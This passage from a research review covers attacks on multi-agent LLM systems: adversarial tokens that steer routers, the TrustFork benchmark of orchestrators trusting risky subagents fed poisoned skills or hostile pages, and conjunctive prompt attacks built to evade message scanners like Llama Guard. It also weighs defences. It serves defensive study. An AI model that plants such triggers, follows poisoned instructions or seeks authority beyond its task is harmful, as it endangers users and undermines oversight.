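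An adaptive attacker who knew exactly how the router worked then added up to 16 tokens to each request. Three tokens were enough to push EmbedLLM's failure rate above 86%, while ANTAP's stayed between 55% and 63%. ANTAP was much harder to steer, but it still sent most harmful requests to agents that complied. It had only 32 calibration examples for this task, so more data might help. The measurement was also crude, because any response without one of 15 refusal phrases counted as compliance, even if it was useless to an attacker.

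Measured competence also depends on who controls the tests. Alsheich and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the questions or the answers. As with the trial queries described earlier, an agent may also recognise the test or change after passing it.

### Trust in a displayed name

An orchestrator may also see labels showing which model each subagent uses, whether that model is a top or cheaper one, and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* presents TrustFork, a benchmark that measures how these labels affect whose advice an orchestrator follows and which subagent it allows to act.

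In each task, an orchestrator works with four subagents on a job such as freeing disk space. One subagent has a risky goal, which is to ignore danger, carry out an attack or seek more authority. The other three serve the user. The danger comes from a poisoned skill (an add-on that an agent can run), a hostile web page, corrupted memory or a chain of several steps. The benchmark has 30 scenarios with 63 versions each, or 1,890 tasks. The versions vary the subagents' labels, the risky goal and how many subagents the orchestrator must consult. The benchmark can change a subagent's label without changing the model behind it.

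The tests covered eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Each ran under up to three harnesses, the programs that connect an orchestrator to its subagents. The 16 resulting systems produced 27,826 valid runs.

When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let the risky subagent carry out the work in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across the 16 systems. The average gives every system equal weight, although some may have had few conflicts. These conflicts were uncommon, and the risky subagent kept control after a contradiction in 760 runs, about 2.7% of all valid runs.

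Systems that handled conflicts badly didn't always cause more harm. Kimi-K2.6 followed the risky subagent in every recorded conflict, but its harm score was 13.6 out of 100. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 48.6% of conflicts and scored 20.5. An operator who checks only the final state could therefore miss an orchestrator that ignores warnings. But many of the ignored warnings may have concerned actions that did little damage.

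Labels appeared to have a large effect on which responses the orchestrator received. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on actions was smaller. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true family labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Swapping the displayed names of two models increased how often the risky subagent received work, from 64.2% to 79.1% of tasks.

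The size of these effects is uncertain because the design doesn't fully separate labels from models. Each scenario has 63 versions, one for each combination of seven ways of presenting identity, three risky goals and three consultation rules, so each combination appears with only one of the four pools of models. In the paper's examples, the pool changes along with the label. Some of the difference between true and false labels may therefore come from the models behind them, and a cleaner test would run every label with every pool.

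### More advice, but little change in control

Consulting more subagents made the orchestrator less likely to adopt unsafe advice. In tasks with at least one unsafe response, it adopted unsafe advice 63.8% of the time when it could choose how many subagents to consult, and 33.5% of the time when it had to consult all four. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread beyond the original response fell by only five percentage points, from 28.6%.

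When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, more tasks had evidence against the risky response (35.2%, up from 16.2%), but more also had evidence supporting it (64.5%, up from 39.0%). A safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%, so the orchestrator usually didn't act on the safer advice it received.

When the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterward. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. After a correction from another model family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of tasks, compared with 24.0% after a correction from the same family. These comparisons don't prove that timing or model family caused the differences, since easier cases may also produce earlier and clearer corrections.

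Sometimes the orchestrator never received the safer response. One reached it in 65.6% of tasks under the OpenCode harness and 51.3% under Pi, but only 20.0% under OpenClaw. The hospital could choose its agents well and still lose the benefit if the harness doesn't pass on what they write.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored all of these runs. To check its scores, two experts rated 96 runs without seeing the model's scores, and a third resolved their disagreements. The model agreed with the experts in 89 of the 96 runs (92.7%) on whether the risky subagent had kept control despite contradiction. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72 for this measure. Kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.80 for the other measures.

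This is reasonable agreement for such a complex judgement, but the error could still be substantial. Together, the two figures imply that only about 15 of the 96 runs showed the failure. Seven disagreements are a lot compared with 15 cases, so the 72% rate is less reliable than the general finding that orchestrators often ignore contradictions.

### Three defences for the orchestrator

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tested three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The first hid the labels. The second, called attestation, kept the labels and proved they were genuine. The third required a check before the system changed anything. The table gives results for OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi, in that order. Missed risk and final harm are scored from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

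| Defence | Missed risk | Final harm | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 / 25.7 / 23.1 | 17.6 / 16.7 / 20.6 | 153 / 285 / 132 |
| Hidden labels | 16.0 / 19.5 / 14.0 | 18.1 / 14.4 / 22.1 | 270 / 287 / 160 |
| Verified identity | 20.6 / 26.6 / 15.1 | 24.1 / 16.9 / 23.4 | 266 / 269 / 139 |
| Check before action | 13.4 / 32.0 / 15.2 | 17.3 / 17.7 / 21.6 | 341 / 370 / 187 |

Hiding the labels produced the most consistent improvement, with better results on 20 of 24 comparisons (eight measures under each of three harnesses). But average harm barely changed, from 18.3 without a defence to 18.2 with hidden labels. Under OpenCode and Pi, final harm rose slightly even though the orchestrator noticed more risks. There is therefore stronger evidence that hiding labels improves an orchestrator's judgement than that it prevents damage.

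Verified identity increased final harm under all three harnesses, most of all under OpenCode. According to the paper, this happened because proof of identity makes a label more credible. A certificate can prove which model a subagent runs on, but that model may still have read a poisoned page or received harmful instructions, so an orchestrator is wrong to treat the certificate as evidence of good advice.

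Checking before action improved six of the eight measures under OpenCode and Pi, but made six worse under OpenClaw, where safer responses rarely reached the orchestrator. A check can do little if the checker lacks the information needed to spot the problem. Even where checking before action helped overall, its effect on final harm was small and inconsistent. The results for all three defences come from a single orchestrator, and others might respond differently.

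### Attacks that depend on the route

Most of the defences so far look at one agent or one message at a time. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies attacks that these defences can miss. Each attack combines a phrase in the user's query with an instruction hidden in one compromised agent. Each part looks harmless on its own, and the attack is designed to work only when the router sends the phrase to that agent.

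In the simulation, a client agent divides each query into segments and sends them to other agents, which are connected in a star, a chain or a more general network without loops. Without optimisation, the attack succeeded 23% to 33% of the time on average, depending on the model. When the attacker optimised both the route and the placement of the attack's two parts, this rose to 60% to 65%. After optimisation, several tools that scan individual messages, including versions of Llama Guard, became much worse at detecting the attack, and the smaller ones detected almost nothing.

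The success rates may not carry over to real routers. The simulated router sends account-related segments to the compromised agent with a set probability, and a second parameter raises that probability when the phrase is present. The attack optimises this second parameter, although under the threat model the attacker can't change the router. Part of the increase therefore comes from assuming that the attacker can steer the route. Arif and colleagues ran 50 trials per configuration and counted an attack as successful when a marker word appeared in the output, which doesn't measure real harm.

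The two parts weren't always harmless separately. In one setting with Mistral-7B, the hidden instruction alone produced the marker in half the trials, so ordinary testing of that agent would probably have exposed it.

The basic mechanism could still affect the hospital. Suppose the outside specialist contains a hidden instruction that is triggered by a phrase in a referral letter. The specialist passes the hospital's tests because the questions don't contain the phrase, and a scanner finds nothing suspicious in the letter. If the router picked four of the 20 agents at random, the phrase would reach the specialist a fifth of the time. If the router always sent drug-interaction questions to the specialist, the phrase would reach it every time. The attacker wouldn't need to manipulate the router, because good routing is predictable.

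### How the defences fit together

The four main defences protect different parts of the process, so choosing one with good test results doesn't remove the need for the others.

| Defence | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured competence | False claims about skill | A capable agent with an unknown backdoor |
| Hidden labels | Undue trust in a familiar name | Convincing but harmful advice |
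| Verified identity | Impersonation | A genuine agent that has read a hostile page |
| Check before action | A harmful action that the checker recognises | A leak while an agent is reading the record |

Testing agents' competence works well with hiding their model names. The hospital could test each agent on questions like its own, let the router use the results, and give the orchestrator neutral names such as A and B. The orchestrator would lose any useful information in the model names, but the router would already have better evidence of how well each agent performs. Writing style might still reveal the model behind a response.

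Verified identity is more useful in the hospital's records than in the orchestrator's instructions. The system needs to know that an agent is the one it tested, and a stable identity prevents whitewashing. The registry can check an agent's identity before selection without showing the certificate to the orchestrator.

Checks add time to every query. Under OpenCode, requiring a check more than doubled the time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds. The hospital could reserve checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as changing a prescription or sending a record outside the hospital. The checker should come from a different model family if possible, and it needs access to the evidence behind the proposed action as well as the recommendation.

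None of these defences keeps a patient's record private once the router has sent it to a malicious agent. For a sensitive query, the hospital would still need the exposure limits or pared-down queries described earlier. An attacker's agent might be chosen even then, but it would receive less private information.
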